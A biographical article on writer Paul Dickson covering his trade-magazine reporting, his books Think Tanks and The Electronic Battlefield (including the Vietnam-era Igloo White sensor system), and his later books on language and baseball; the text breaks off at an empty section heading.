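# Paul Dickson, American nonfiction writer and author of The Electronic Battlefield

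## Education, Navy service, reporting and Think Tanks, 1961–1971

Paul Dickson (born July 30, 1939) is an American freelance writer who has published more than 65 nonfiction books, most of them about the American language, baseball and American history. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Dickson, Paul*, which covers his books up to 2003, also lists one each on ice cream, kites, military food, toasts, softball and the Soviet satellite Sputnik. He lives in Garrett Park, Maryland, just outside Washington, according to Grove Atlantic's publisher biography, *Paul Dickson*.

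Dickson's 1976 book *The Electronic Battlefield* describes how the US military linked remote sensors, computers and weapons during the Vietnam War so that it could find and attack an enemy with few of its own soldiers present. A Penguin Random House author note calls that book and his first, *Think Tanks* (1971), "two works of investigative journalism". Several years of work on a magazine for electronics engineers helped prepare him for both.

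Dickson attended Riverdale Country School, a private school in the Bronx, and graduated from Wesleyan University in Connecticut in 1961. He joined the Navy and served as a cryptologist aboard the aircraft carrier Franklin D. Roosevelt. After working briefly on Wall Street, he joined McGraw-Hill, a large publisher of business and technical periodicals, first in public relations and then as a reporter.

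Wesleyan later honoured him as a distinguished alumnus, but sources differ on the year. The author note for the 2012 reissue of *The Electronic Battlefield* gives 1996, while his National Speakers Bureau profile gives 2001. Either is plausible for an alumni award, since they were the 35th and 40th anniversaries of his graduation. The author note appears to be the later of the two biographies, so its date may be a correction, but this is weak evidence for preferring it.

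### Reporting for Electronics

Dickson reported for *Electronics*, a McGraw-Hill trade magazine published every other Monday. The publisher solicited subscriptions only from people who worked in electronics technology. Many of these readers worked for companies that sold to the armed forces, or hoped to, and needed to know which programmes had money, which had lost it, and who in the Pentagon would decide. A reporter in the Washington bureau therefore had reason to follow the budgets of individual military programmes and to cultivate mid-level officials whom general newspapers seldom quoted.

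On 16 October 1967, as Washington regional editor of *Electronics*, Dickson reported in "Long-term R&D goes on short rations" that the Vietnam War was drawing research money away from long-range projects and into equipment that troops could use almost at once. Few programmes had been cut outright, but they were growing more slowly than the services and the industry had expected, and "defer" had become the fashionable word for this.

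The Pentagon's research chief, the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, insisted that projects have a "stated requirement", which Dickson translated as "can we use it right away in Vietnam?" Projects that passed this test and were 18 to 24 months from completion got generous support. A contractor who could promise a production design for night-fighting or electronic countermeasure equipment within two years could more or less set his own terms. Firms working on light-sensitive materials, a related field where results would take longer, were short of funding.

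Dickson also traced the rule's effect on individual contracts. Fort Monmouth, an Army electronics centre in New Jersey, wanted a countermortar radar, which locates an enemy mortar by tracking its shells. Emerson Electric proposed a phased array, an antenna that steers its beam electronically, but ITT Gilfillan won the contract with a conventional radar that scans mechanically. An executive at another military supplier told Dickson that current needs had kept the military from taking a chance on the newer technology.

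Night-vision work was divided the same way. Long-distance work had to wait, while work on jungle warfare and on defending bases against infiltration was "going full blast". The money for base defense went to machines that help a garrison detect people approaching in the dark, which is close to the subject of The Electronic Battlefield, the book Dickson published nine years later.

Dickson was careful not to blame the slowdown in American research spending entirely on the war. A sidebar to the article used figures from the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds basic research, to show that average annual growth in total research spending had slowed from 9.5% between 1958 and 1965 to less than 7%. But defence had already fallen from about half of that spending in 1953–1961 to just over 30%, partly because space and medical programmes had grown so much.

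An Air Force spokesman gave a different reason for the end of one project, a three-dimensional radar that had been stalled for three years. The spokesman said the services that were supposed to share it could not agree on the specifications.

Ernest Wood, an official in the research chief's office, expected the Pentagon to "come out about even", with some technologies advancing quickly as others fell behind. Donald MacArthur, who ran the projects furthest from completion, conceded that his side was slipping because budgets were flat and prices were rising. The gloomiest forecasts came from unnamed people in industry, who had contracts to lose. Dickson printed all of these views for readers who knew the programmes well enough to spot his errors.

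The bureau was small, and its reporters covered more than defence. The same issue credits Dickson with Washington reporting for an article on Apollo 4, a test flight in the Moon programme, and his bureau manager, Robert Skole, wrote the piece that follows Dickson's, on the Post Office's plans for automatic mail sorting. (The co-author "R. Skole" on Dickson's 1996 guide to halls of fame is presumably the same man.)

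The date Dickson left McGraw-Hill is slightly uncertain. *Dickson, Paul* lists him as an editor there in New York from 1964 to 1969, whereas the biographies used by publishers and lecture agents say he has freelanced full-time since 1968. The 1 April masthead of *Electronics* (1968) still lists him in the Washington bureau, so he cannot have left much before that spring, but he could have left in either year. More sources give 1968, though they share so much wording that they probably go back to one original. McGraw-Hill had its headquarters in New York, but both mastheads put Dickson in Washington.

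### Making a living as a freelance

Early in his career, Dickson was a contributing editor at *EYE*, a short-lived rock-and-roll magazine from the Hearst Corporation. Over the years he also sold articles to newspapers, including the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times*, and to magazines as different as *The Nation*, *Town & Country*, *Smithsonian* and *Esquire*.

Dickson's early articles ranged well beyond military electronics. *The Nation* published his article on country music lyrics, which *Florida Today* reprinted in March 1970. A year later, the *Washington Monthly* published "A Congressional Garden of Verse", his whimsical look at the accidental poetry in speeches from the *Congressional Record*.

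Dickson found outside money for his two investigative books, *Think Tanks* and *The Electronic Battlefield* (1976). According to the author note for *The Electronic Battlefield*, the American Political Science Association gave him a University Fellowship for reporters to do *Think Tanks*, and the Fund for Investigative Journalism later supported his attempts to get Pentagon files declassified for the 1976 book. Neither subject could be researched quickly because so much of the material was private or secret, and magazine fees do not easily cover months of research for a book.

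The Globalist's *Paul Dickson*, another author note, lists him as a contributing editor at *Washingtonian* magazine and a consulting editor at the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster. It also describes him as a founder and former president of Washington Independent Writers, an association of freelancers in the capital. The National Speakers Bureau calls him a "founding member" of the association and adds that he belongs to the National Press Club, has lectured to trade and professional groups, has been a commentator on the American language for National Public Radio, and has given hundreds of interviews about his books. In an early interview, in December 1971, he discussed *Think Tanks* on NBC's *Today* show.

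### Think Tanks

A think tank is an organisation that does research and gives advice on policy for pay, often for government. A much narrower definition would leave some think tanks out. Brookings' *The Fifth Estate* (2016), a later survey of the field, quotes one scholar on how much they differ in size, money, staff, ideology and areas of work, and another on how much they differ in their balance of research and advocacy.

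In the early 1970s people used the term more loosely still. David J. Scheffer, in *Think Tanks: Public Power in Private Hands*, an article for the student newspaper the *Harvard Crimson* in 1972, counted about 600 in the United States and sorted them by who paid:

| Kind of think tank | Rough number, 1972 | Scheffer's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Attached to the federal government by annual contract | 75 | RAND, Bellcomm |
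| Nonprofit, either independent or part of a university | 200 | Stanford Research Institute, Hudson Institute |
| Profit-making firms | 300 | Arthur D. Little, General Electric's TEMPO group |
| Supported mainly by foundations and individuals | "a handful" | Brookings Institution, Institute for Policy Studies |

Their work ranged from nuclear contingency plans to freeze-dried food and the question of where to put Disneyland.

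In *Think Tanks*, Dickson surveyed the field through its individual institutes, and the review in *Science* suggests that this was the book's strongest part. The reviewer, Harold Orlans, wrote in January 1972 that Dickson was good at describing the institutes' work and very good at conveying the special character of each place. He also found Dickson's judgments "refreshingly direct".

Later writers have taken from *Think Tanks* the idea of the think tank as a bridge. Brookings, 45 years later, gives Dickson, a journalist, as its example of the many "scholars" who see think tanks as linking knowledge with power, and science and technology with policymaking. That description makes think tanks sound harmless, as institutes that carry findings from researchers to the officials who have authority.

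Voters don't choose think tanks' researchers or research questions, and in 1971 they could rarely read the findings. Ronald Steel, a writer on foreign affairs who reviewed *Think Tanks* for the *Boston Globe* that October, saw a multi-billion-dollar business that was transforming America and might even be acting as "a kind of secret government".

The book's timing strongly encouraged that reading. In June 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND employee, leaked the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of its decisions on Vietnam. The leak caused an uproar over whether RAND, a private corporation working largely for the Air Force, had been deciding the course of the war without the public's knowledge. Reviewers received *Think Tanks* within months of the leak.

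The phrase "secret government" combines two charges, one about authority and one about secrecy, and the evidence for them is uneven. Scheffer had a good answer to the charge about authority. The Pentagon Papers showed that elected and appointed officials made the policy, with RAND's people as advisers. RAND had helped to improve Air Force methods in Vietnam, but in other studies it argued against the whole strategic bombing programme, and the bombing continued. If RAND had been governing in secret, it would presumably have got its way more often.

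Still, advice can shape a decision without settling it. Scheffer thought the usual practice, in which specialists analyse a problem and then leave the decision to the client, was artificial, because useful advice depends on the politics and administration that follow. He wanted analysts and clients to work together to the end, as the New York City RAND Institute was trying to do with city officials. That would probably improve the advice, but it would also make it harder for an outsider to tell who had decided what, which was Steel's original concern.

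The charge of secrecy is much harder to answer. Scheffer wrote that so much of think tanks' output was classified or belonged to private clients that most Americans had no way of knowing what they produced. The one exception he offered was Dickson's book, which he called "a good survey". He also argued that analysts are easier to hold to account than politicians because they leave written records of their reasoning. But those records only help people who are allowed to see them, which by his own description excluded most of the public.

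Sources disagree about who published the first edition of *Think Tanks*. The Globalist gives Scribner, and some lists of Dickson's works give Ballantine. Scholarly bibliographies generally give Atheneum, as does the one in Encyclopedia.com's article "Think Tanks", although it misspells the author's name as "Dixon". The publisher was almost certainly Atheneum, which also published Dickson's next book, on ice cream. Atheneum merged with Scribner in the late 1970s, which would explain the Scribner attribution. Ballantine mainly published paperbacks, so its edition was most likely the paperback.

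## The Electronic Battlefield, from magazine reporting to book, 1970–1976

The electronic battlefield, the subject of Dickson's second investigative book, began as a proposal from a think tank, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit Pentagon contractor. About forty people belonged to its Jason division, including some of America's best-known physicists, who did secret military work alongside their university jobs. In 1966 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara asked for a study of whether technology could close the trails North Vietnam used to send soldiers and supplies into the South.

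### The Jason proposal, 1966

The 47 scientists who worked on the study under Jason told McNamara that his bombing campaign was failing. They wrote that as of July 1966 it had had "no measurable direct effect" on North Vietnam's ability to support the war in the South. The country had little industry to destroy, and most of its weapons came from abroad. They proposed a barrier instead. *Science Against the People* (Brown, Brown and colleagues, 1972) quotes their text at length from the Pentagon Papers. The booklet is an anti-war polemic against Jason, but its passages on the barrier come from the government's own history.

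The barrier would consist of mines and detectors placed by aircraft, and perhaps a manned "fence" near the coast. To stop people on foot, aircraft would scatter small mines over a rugged, almost empty area of about 100 by 20 kilometres, from the demilitarized zone between the two Vietnams into Laos. Acoustic detectors would pick up the explosions. To stop trucks, aircraft would place a detector every mile or so along the usable roads in another area of about 100 by 40 kilometres. Patrol aircraft would monitor all the detectors day and night and call in strikes with cluster bombs, which scatter many small explosives over a wide area.

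The scientists estimated that the barrier would cost about $800 million a year, mostly for mines and cluster bombs. They wanted 20 million mines a month but only 1,600 acoustic sensors. They expected the North Vietnamese to adapt by sweeping mines, fooling the sensors and moving more anti-aircraft guns to the roads. Because a barrier made from existing parts might work only briefly, they foresaw a "battle of the barrier" in which the United States would keep introducing better devices.

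McNamara ordered the system that September. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the project should have a manager, but they worried that it would take money from their services' existing programmes. McNamara put the work under the Pentagon's research chief, whose wartime priorities Dickson covered for *Electronics* a year later. The new office had a deliberately vague name, the Defense Communications Planning Group.

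### How Igloo White worked

The system against trucks in Laos began operating on 1 December 1967, and in June 1968 the military renamed it Igloo White. Major Philip Caine described it in *Igloo White* (1970), a secret Air Force history. The process ran like this:

1. Aircraft dropped sensors in strings of three to six along roads and around suspected truck parks. Some lodged in the trees and others in the ground. Acoustic sensors picked up sound, and seismic sensors picked up vibration.
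2. A passing truck set off a sensor, which radioed its own identity code.
3. An EC-121, a large propeller aircraft circling over the area, relayed the signal to the Infiltration Surveillance Center, at Nakhon Phanom air base in Thailand.
4. Seismic signals went straight into the centre's IBM computers, while specialists assessed the sounds before entering them. The computers updated a screen every minute and printed a report every five minutes.
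5. An analyst interpreted the pattern of signals and passed likely targets to the officers who directed the aircraft.

A sensor's code identified the sensor but did not give its position, so the centre could locate a truck only as accurately as it knew where the sensor had landed. This was a serious weakness at first because, until March 1968, the main aircraft for dropping sensors was a Navy patrol plane that was vulnerable to ground fire and left them in irregular patterns.

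In November 1969 the Air Force began using the sensors to predict where a truck would be. A fighter pilot and an intelligence officer sat at two screens on a balcony in the control room. If they judged a set of signals genuine, they called up a map on which a "worm" moved along the road at the truck's calculated speed. The computer estimated when the truck would reach one of several preset points, and the officers called in a strike on that point for that minute. The weapons usually covered about 3,000 feet of road and 1,100 feet on either side of it.

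The historian Paul Edwards, in *The Closed World* (1996), described how the jets' computers guided them automatically to the right square on the map. This fairly describes the navigation, but in Caine's account people still decided what counted as a target. They compared one sensor's readings with another's, or had someone listen in, before they called for an attack.

Igloo White differed from what Jason had proposed. By July 1968 the mines, which would have taken up much of Jason's budget, had proved relatively ineffective. The Air Force had also suspended the part of the system aimed at people on foot because it lacked the resources. The remaining system was used mainly to follow traffic and find targets for bombers, although Jason had proposed the barrier because bombing was not working.

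Caine reported many faults. The relay system at first lost 40 to 60 percent of the data, though by early 1969 it was losing only about 17 percent. Signals sometimes dropped out because American aircraft were jamming radios and radar to support B-52 raids. At Khe Sanh, a Marine base under siege in early 1968, American bombs and shells set off so many sensors that the operators could not log all the signals. The US command in Vietnam nevertheless credited the system with helping to direct the air and artillery strikes that broke the siege.

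Caine thought the system satisfactory and improving, and some of his figures support him. An Air Force study found that the sensors' truck counts were close to those of airborne observers. Between November 1968 and November 1969, the estimated flow of supplies through Laos fell from 29 tons a day to 12. But the Air Force also used the sensors to measure traffic and judge its own campaigns, so the 12-ton estimate probably depended partly on the system whose success it was supposed to show.

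Independent confirmation of strike results was scarce. In the winter of 1969–70, nobody observed the results of 64 percent of the strikes by the fast jets assigned to the new method, mostly because of the weather. In the previous winter's large campaign, the sensors had helped locate about 38 percent of the truck parks that aircraft attacked but only 15 percent of the trucks. The system was useful for intelligence, but the evidence that it could find and destroy moving trucks was much weaker.

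### From Westmoreland's speech to the 1971 article

General William Westmoreland, the Army's Chief of Staff and former commander in Vietnam, gave the first official public account of the electronic battlefield in a speech on 14 October 1969. He said computers and sensors would allow a future army to find, track and target an enemy "almost instantaneously", so it would need far fewer soldiers to hold the enemy in place. He expected Americans to "welcome and applaud" machines that replaced men.

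In May 1971 the *Washington Monthly* published "The Electronic Battlefield: Wiring Down the War", by Dickson and fellow journalist John Rothchild. In January 1972 the University of Oregon's student newspaper, the Oregon Daily Emerald (1972), printed a long piece on the same subject that may be the second half of their article. It was almost certainly a reprint, because its writer says the Army hopes to have its experimental TRICAP division operating "by this summer", and the Army formed that division in the spring of 1971. That date and the heavy use of trade magazines both fit Dickson and Rothchild's article. The newspaper page names no author, however, so the attribution is plausible but unproven. The piece is still good evidence of what critics knew and argued at the time.

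Much of what outsiders knew came from the trade press. In February 1970 *Product Engineering* warned that Congress was about to finance another multi-billion-dollar programme while learning almost nothing about it. The magazine reported that more than 800 contractors had attended a briefing the month before, and that the organisers had turned away more than twice as many for lack of space. Senator William Proxmire, who raised the matter in the Senate that July, took his information from trade, business and military magazines. Senator Barry Goldwater responded as though Proxmire had given away a secret. The amount of information in the trade press probably helps explain how Dickson, a freelance writer, could take on the subject, since he had spent years reporting for a trade magazine.

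The *Emerald* piece complains mainly that nobody could hold the programme to account. The programme had no budget line of its own. The Pentagon had divided the work among several dozen contractors, with none in overall charge, and had published no timetable and no original cost estimate against which to measure overruns. The piece also says there was no central office to question or blame. That is overstated, because the Defense Communications Planning Group was such an office, at least for the sensors, and its director, Major General John Deane, is one of the witnesses the piece quotes. The complaint about the budget is stronger. The Joint Chiefs had predicted in 1966 that the services' own programmes would have to pay, and money spread across those programmes would be hard for Congress to trace.

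Proxmire also objected that sensors could not tell soldiers from women and children. Deane answered that an acoustic sensor might pick up voices that revealed who was there. Otherwise, he said, commanders had to rely on knowing where friendly forces were, and the commanders he had known would not fire if they had doubts. This gave American troops some protection, but it gave very little to villagers whose movements no commander was following. The danger was greatest where sensors detected people on foot. A convoy moving at night on a supply road in Laos was much more likely to be military, though even there the sensors could not identify the drivers.

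The piece also looks ahead to machines that would make more of the decisions. The Advanced Research Projects Agency, which awarded research contracts for the Secretary of Defense, put almost $30 million into the electronic battlefield in 1970. One of its projects was an unmanned attack helicopter that could detect moving targets. Pentagon money also supported artificial intelligence research at the Stanford Research Institute, where a robot could pick out wooden blocks and knock them over, and at MIT, where another could tell faces apart. The writer admits that some of the agency's other research had no official connection to the battlefield, but thinks the Pentagon was "not spending money on these projects for nothing". The spending is weak evidence of a plan, since the agency also paid for research with no immediate military use, and the helicopter is a much better example.

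### The Senate's figures and the military's case

Proxmire wanted to know what the system cost, how it had performed in Southeast Asia, whether it would encourage the United States to join more guerrilla wars, and whether the government would use it at home. The last question was reasonable because the US Border Patrol already had heat-sensing devices, and *Electronics* reported that war-tested sensors were under the White House lawn. Senator John Stennis, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, promised answers. In November 1970 a subcommittee of three senators, including Goldwater, held three days of closed hearings.

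The senators never agreed on what the programme had cost. Proxmire said in 1970 that it had already cost more than $2 billion. Stennis immediately replied that the figure was no more than $1.685 billion. The subcommittee then found that Congress had appropriated $3.25 billion, though the Pentagon had not spent all of it. An appropriation is permission to spend and can be much larger than spending so far, so this figure does not contradict the lower ones. But Proxmire and Stennis both seem to have meant actual costs, and they still differed by more than $300 million. No budget line defined the programme, so each could reasonably count different things. *Business Week* estimated the eventual cost at $20 billion. The Army dismissed that estimate but did not offer a full one of its own.

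The military answered its critics by arguing that sensors saved American lives. Officers told the subcommittee that sensors around American camps gave early warning of attacks, and described fights in which they had killed hundreds of the enemy without losing a man. A General Williamson recalled a night when his cooks helped kill 78 attackers and then boasted of serving a hot breakfast on time. John Foster, the Pentagon's research chief, had made a similar case to the Senate in 1969. Soldiers buried sensors beside a trail, waited behind sandbags and called in artillery when the enemy arrived. Foster said no enemy had ever got through such a field.

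Foster's absolute claims deserve some suspicion, especially since he was the official responsible for the programme. But the case for sensors around a camp is good, because the defenders knew the ground and where their own people were, and a false alarm might lose them only some sleep and ammunition. (One major testified that by then the interpreters had replaced the term "false alarm" with "non targetable activation".) That case doesn't settle whether sensors worked as well over hundreds of miles of road in Laos, where nobody was on hand to check.

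Brown and colleagues gathered evidence of the cheap countermeasures Jason had predicted. An open pail of urine in the forest, for instance, could make an airborne "people sniffer" falsely detect a platoon. They also pointed out that, despite Igloo White, the North Vietnamese attacked with tanks and other heavy equipment inside South Vietnam in the spring of 1972.

### The book of 1976

To turn this subject into a book, Dickson needed documents that the Pentagon had kept secret. For example, the Air Force classified Caine's history, which described the system's failures, as secret and barred foreigners from seeing it. The public could not read it, but the Air Force sent a copy to the RAND Corporation, a contractor and one of the think tanks in Dickson's first book.

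Dickson's grant for this work came from the Fund for Investigative Journalism. The philanthropist Philip Stern had set up the fund because he believed small sums could help aggressive reporters do a great deal of good. Its first grant, according to Nieman Reports' *21st Century Muckrakers*, was $250 to Seymour Hersh in 1969. Hersh used it to begin the reporting that exposed the massacre of Vietnamese civilians by American soldiers at My Lai, and the fund later gave him another $2,000.

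Indiana University Press published *The Electronic Battlefield* in 1976, a year after the war ended. It has 244 pages, including a 12-page bibliography and an index. According to Kirkus Reviews, Dickson starts with the Jason proposal, then covers air-dropped listening devices, cameras that work in the dark, laser guidance and ever smaller "bomblets", the explosives inside a cluster bomb. He also discusses the Pentagon's failure to show the programme in its budget, an issue Proxmire had pressed in 1970. An appendix contains Westmoreland's 1969 speech in full.

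The book also covers remotely piloted vehicles, the 1970s name for what people now call drones, though some writers of the time distinguished between the two terms. In Science for the People's *Toys Against the People (Or Remote Warfare)* (1973), the activist group New England Action Research used "drone" only for an aircraft that followed a programme or simple radio commands. A remotely piloted vehicle sent back pictures or other sensor data, so a distant pilot could fly it almost as if on board. In Vietnam the military used such aircraft to scatter propaganda leaflets, among other jobs, and the leaflet planes were nicknamed "Bullshit Bombers".

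The reviewer's most serious warning was that remote control greatly widened the range of wars an administration could fight without risking American lives or asking Congress to declare war. The reviewer did not credit this point to Dickson, so it may be a response to the book rather than a summary of its argument. Dickson knew of the concern by 1976. Proxmire had asked in 1970 whether the system would draw the United States into more guerrilla wars.

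New England Action Research had already developed the same worry into a full argument. The group estimated that a war fought with cheap pilotless aircraft might cost hundreds of millions of dollars instead of tens of billions, and argued that Congress did not effectively control sums that small. It also argued that no Americans would be killed or captured, so no grieving families would protest. The cost estimate was very speculative, since most of the aircraft were still in testing or under study.

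The history of the electronic battlefield suggests that the group may have put too much weight on low cost. The programme cost well over a billion dollars, yet Proxmire found that most of the senators he spoke to had never heard of it. Secrecy and scattered budgets had been enough to hide it. The point about casualties is harder to dismiss, because it would apply even to an expensive war that everyone knew about.

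Kirkus Reviews gave the book a mixed review. Its reviewer found it less savvy and less comprehensive than *The Superwarriors* (1975), by the veteran military reporter James Canan, and called Dickson's treatment "no model of care or penetration". But the reviewer also thought Dickson had concisely assembled "some important and horrifying material" within a narrower field than Canan's. The reviewer found the speech by Westmoreland, an enthusiast for the system, the most frightening part.

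That verdict suggests the book is more valuable for its collected evidence than for its analysis, and later scholars have used it that way. Academic work on the origins of drone warfare cites the 2012 reissue for its account of the sensor network. openDemocracy's *american way of bombing* counts that network among the three crucial elements of today's drone wars that the United States assembled while bombing Indochina.

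## Books on popular culture, language and baseball, 1973–2017

While researching *The Electronic Battlefield*, Dickson also published books on much lighter subjects. *The Great American Ice Cream Book* came out in 1973 and *The Future of the Workplace* in 1975, followed in 1977 by a guide to kites, yo-yos and other "childlike diversions". In *Chow* (1978), he returned to the armed forces to write about their food. By the time he gave a talk, announced by the Library of Congress, on *The Dickson Baseball Dictionary* (2009), he was concentrating on language, baseball and 20th-century history.

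Money probably explains part of the change. Dickson had needed grants for both of his investigative books, whereas *Toasts* (1981) began with a book of Victorian toasts he bought at a yard sale for a dime. People started coming to him for toasts, and he saw a market. In *Deconstructing the American language* (2007), he told the Washington Examiner that the book had taken less time than any of his others and had been selling for years. He advised other freelancers to write at least one such "perennial" and to have other work to fall back on.

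*The Official Rules* (1978) was another book that kept earning money. It collects Murphy's Law (if anything can go wrong, it will) and similar sayings, with notes on their origins. *Dickson, Paul* dates it to 1980, but that must be a later edition, because Dickson promoted the book on the *Tonight Show* on 22 May 1979, trading favourite sayings with the host, Johnny Carson. He later produced versions for lawyers, golfers, the home and the office. According to its subtitle, a 2013 edition contains 5,427 laws, principles and axioms.

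### Collecting words

Dickson generally compiled his language books by gathering large numbers of short items with other people's help. He compared the way he recruited helpers to Tom Sawyer and the fence, because he told everyone what a good time he was having until they joined in. Many of his best helpers were other writers, and he collected items for them in return. For *Family Words* (1988) he gathered words that only one family used, such as "niblings" for nieces and nephews. So many readers responded with their own that he revised the book ten years later.

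*Labels for Locals* (1997) covers what to call the people of a place. In an online interview, *A Chat With Paul Dickson* (2006), Dickson explained that he usually wrote to the editor of the local newspaper to find out, but in Yonkers, where he grew up, one paper used "Yonkersonian" and the other "Yonkersite". He also asked people who lived in a place or had once lived there. Very few of the names are official. Massachusetts adopted "Bay Stater" by law and Michigan adopted "Michiganian", although many people in Michigan prefer "Michigander". Dickson preferred names residents chose for themselves, and said that names imposed by outsiders often met resistance.

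He applied the same principle to language in general. He defended "irregardless" as a way of adding emphasis and had little interest in policing other people's usage. This let him collect words without judging whether people should use them, but it left open how many people must use a word before it belongs in a book. On his website, in *Dicksoniana + Dicksonary*, he reports a Guinness record for 2,241 synonyms for "drunk", which he raised to 2,964 in a 2009 book. His finds included "feng-shuied", and a list that long almost certainly contains words that hardly anyone has ever used.

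*War Slang* (1994, revised in 2011) was closer to his earlier reporting. It covers the words and phrases of American fighting forces since the Civil War.

*Authorisms* (2014) is about words coined by writers. Such coinages are hard to attribute because the first person to write a word down may not have invented it. Dickson found most of his candidates in the *Oxford English Dictionary* and in literary databases at the Library of Congress. In the Washington Independent Review of Books' *Interview with Paul Dickson*, he said he had used about 3 percent of what he found, picking the most whimsical because the book was meant "to amuse and educate in that order".

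Some books credit Shakespeare with 1,700 coinages, but Dickson objected in Time's *The Origins of Writerly Words* that this total is right only if it includes phrases such as "brave new world". He put the number of original words at slightly under 500, and pointed out that a "first use" in the *Oxford* dictionary does not mean the writer invented the word. He was less cautious about John Milton, crediting him with 630 new words without explaining how anyone could know that Milton had invented them.

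Dickson also coined words himself. According to Australian Book Review's *Authorisms*, he claimed about fifty but admitted that only two had a real chance of becoming household words. One was "demonym", for a name such as "Liverpudlian". The credit for it rests on his own accounts, which differ slightly. His website lists it simply as his coinage, but in the 2006 interview he said he created it with the help of John Morse at Merriam-Webster.

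The other was "word word", a word repeated to distinguish a thing from something else with the same name. A "book book" is a printed book as opposed to an e-book, "mail mail" comes through the post, and "grass grass" grows on a lawn. The term appears in the *Oxford Companion to the English Language*. Linguists call the pattern contrastive focus reduplication and explain it slightly differently, as a way to pick out the ordinary or most typical kind of a thing. That explanation covers all of Dickson's examples as well as questions like "Do you like-like him?", where the speaker is asking about liking in the full sense and there is no second thing with the same name. Dickson wrote that his term was leaving the technical one "in the dust", but gave no figures.

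### The Dickson Baseball Dictionary

Dickson's most important word book began at a ballpark, where his sons kept asking about the game's vocabulary (why "bunt" and not "bump"?). He promised to find them a baseball dictionary at the library, but there wasn't one, so he wrote it himself. He told this story to Gietschier (2013) in *Henry Chadwick Award*, a profile that marked an award from the Society for American Baseball Research, whose members contributed to every edition of the dictionary.

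He compiled the first edition in about 18 months, and Facts on File published it in April 1989, at the start of the baseball season. Sports Illustrated's *Baseball from A to Zurdo* (1989) puts the work at about two years. Either is fast for more than 5,000 definitions, though Dickson could draw on earlier material, including general sports dictionaries, doctoral theses and books on language. His annotated bibliography ran to seven pages.

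| Edition | Publisher | Terms | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Facts on File | more than 5,000 | 438 |
| 1999 | Harvest Books | about 7,000 | 576 |
| 2009 | W. W. Norton | more than 10,000 | 1,008 |

The entry for "charley horse", a muscle injury, shows how Dickson worked. He gives the earliest printed use he had found, in the *New York World* in 1887, and then sets out competing explanations of the name. In one, several Baltimore players bet on a horse called Charlie, which led the race until it pulled up lame in the final stretch. When a player pulled a tendon the next day, a coach compared him to "our old Charlie horse". Dickson also follows the phrase outside baseball, where by 1946 it was so widely understood that the *Journal of the American Medical Association* could print an article called "Treatment of the Charley Horse".

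The entry's racetrack story is less reliable than the newspaper and the medical journal, which anyone can check. It is an anecdote that could easily have arisen later to explain the phrase. Dickson was open about this kind of uncertainty. He gave "fungo", a practice fly ball, almost two pages and five theories of its origin, one of which compares it to a fungus because neither is quite the real thing.

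Dickson did reach a conclusion about "fan", after another two pages: he took it as a shortening of "fanatic" and dated it to 1896. The Wordorigins review of the second edition, *Book Review* (2002), summarises his case. He rejected the rival theory, which derives "fan" from "the fancy", a term British sporting circles had used for decades, because nobody had found the short form in Britain, or anywhere outside baseball, before baseball writers used it.

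The same review also has the most useful list of errors, including a few typing mistakes (Gary for Greg Maddux) and some confusion about 19th-century baseball, where the records are incomplete and often contradict one another. Other dictionaries had earlier examples of some of Dickson's words, usually by only a year or two, while Dickson had earlier examples of others. The reviewer still thought it the place to start for anyone interested in baseball's language. Sports Illustrated complained that in the first edition Dickson sometimes treated ordinary words as baseball terms, such as "authority" for a hitter who swings with power.

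Dickson deliberately left statistical notations used only by a small group of "statistorians" out of the 1999 edition of *The Dickson Baseball Dictionary*. He included them in the third edition, in 2009, after fantasy baseball had made many of them common. A review on the British fan site BaseballGB described them as the edition's most important group of new terms and found his explanations unusually clear. Dickson also added Spanish words, the vocabulary of performance-enhancing drugs, and new technology such as the PITCHf/x system. Skip McAfee worked on the edition with him, and more than 300 people helped according to the Library of Congress, or more than 400 according to BaseballGB.

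The book won the 1989 Macmillan-SABR Baseball Research Award, and the *Wall Street Journal* called it "a staggering piece of scholarship". In Language Log's *A BIG baseball book*, a linguist who knew nothing about baseball describes turning down a free review copy for that reason, then buying the book anyway for its careful citations and definitions. According to the post, Dickson could document baseball slang this carefully because sports pages are full of it and many of those pages had recently gone online, whereas the slang of many other groups seldom reached print.

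The Christian Science Monitor's *No rain stops play in baseball 'showers'* reports that Dickson's source for "rubinoff", a player who needs a haircut, is one newspaper article from 1937. A single article doesn't show that players often said the word. Dickson could trace other terms much further, such as "rookie", which began as military slang, caught on in baseball, and then spread to police officers, astronauts and senators.

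In 2014 Dickson was working on a fourth edition, which he expected to come out in 2017. Farther Off the Wall's *Day 3 of (at least) 30 baseball book reviews for spring/summer 2020* (2020) still lists the third edition among his baseball books.

### The Hidden Language of Baseball

In *The Hidden Language of Baseball* (2003), Dickson turned from words to the silent signals that catchers, coaches and fielders exchange. There are more than 1,000 of them in a game, according to KBIA's *The Hidden Language of Baseball* (2003), and he traced the practice back to battlefield signals in the Civil War. He told Peter Schilling in an interview for Baseball Prospectus that the idea went back to his great-grandfather, a partner of the Brooklyn owner Charlie Ebbets, who had taught him to study a game and not just watch it. He also wanted to answer people who thought baseball was a contest between individuals,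 and he called the signals "the glue of the game".

Dickson doesn't play baseball, so he relied heavily on interviews. Current players tended to smirk and deny that they stole signs, while retired ones such as Paul Molitor said it went on all the time. The players' unwritten code allowed anyone in uniform, on the field or in the dugout, to steal a sign. Under that code, using a telescope from behind the scoreboard was cheating, though Dickson could find no official rule against it.

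The most famous sign-stealing case is Bobby Thomson's home run, which won the New York Giants the 1951 National League pennant. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2001 that the Giants had been stealing signs up to and including that game. Dickson accepted that they had stolen signs during the season but not that Thomson had known what pitch was coming. Thomson denied knowing, the runner on second base said he couldn't see the catcher's signs, and the Giants had lost 10–0 at home the day before.

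This defence is weak because the runner's view would not matter if someone elsewhere in the park had a telescope, and a team can know the pitches and still lose badly. Dickson's better argument was that the Dodgers' catcher would surely have disguised his signs in such an important game. Disguised signs would have been harder to steal, though not impossible.

The University of Nebraska Press published a revised edition in July 2019, with a new 14-page chapter on electronic devices. Dickson wrote near the end of the 2018 season that the spectre of electronic sign-stealing "has not raised its head". Four months after the book came out, a former Houston Astros pitcher revealed that the team had been using electronics to steal signs. Dickson told Farther Off the Wall that he accepted the penalties but thought the league had got off too lightly, because it had installed the cameras and apparently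 done nothing to prevent their use for spying.

### Bill Veeck and Leo Durocher

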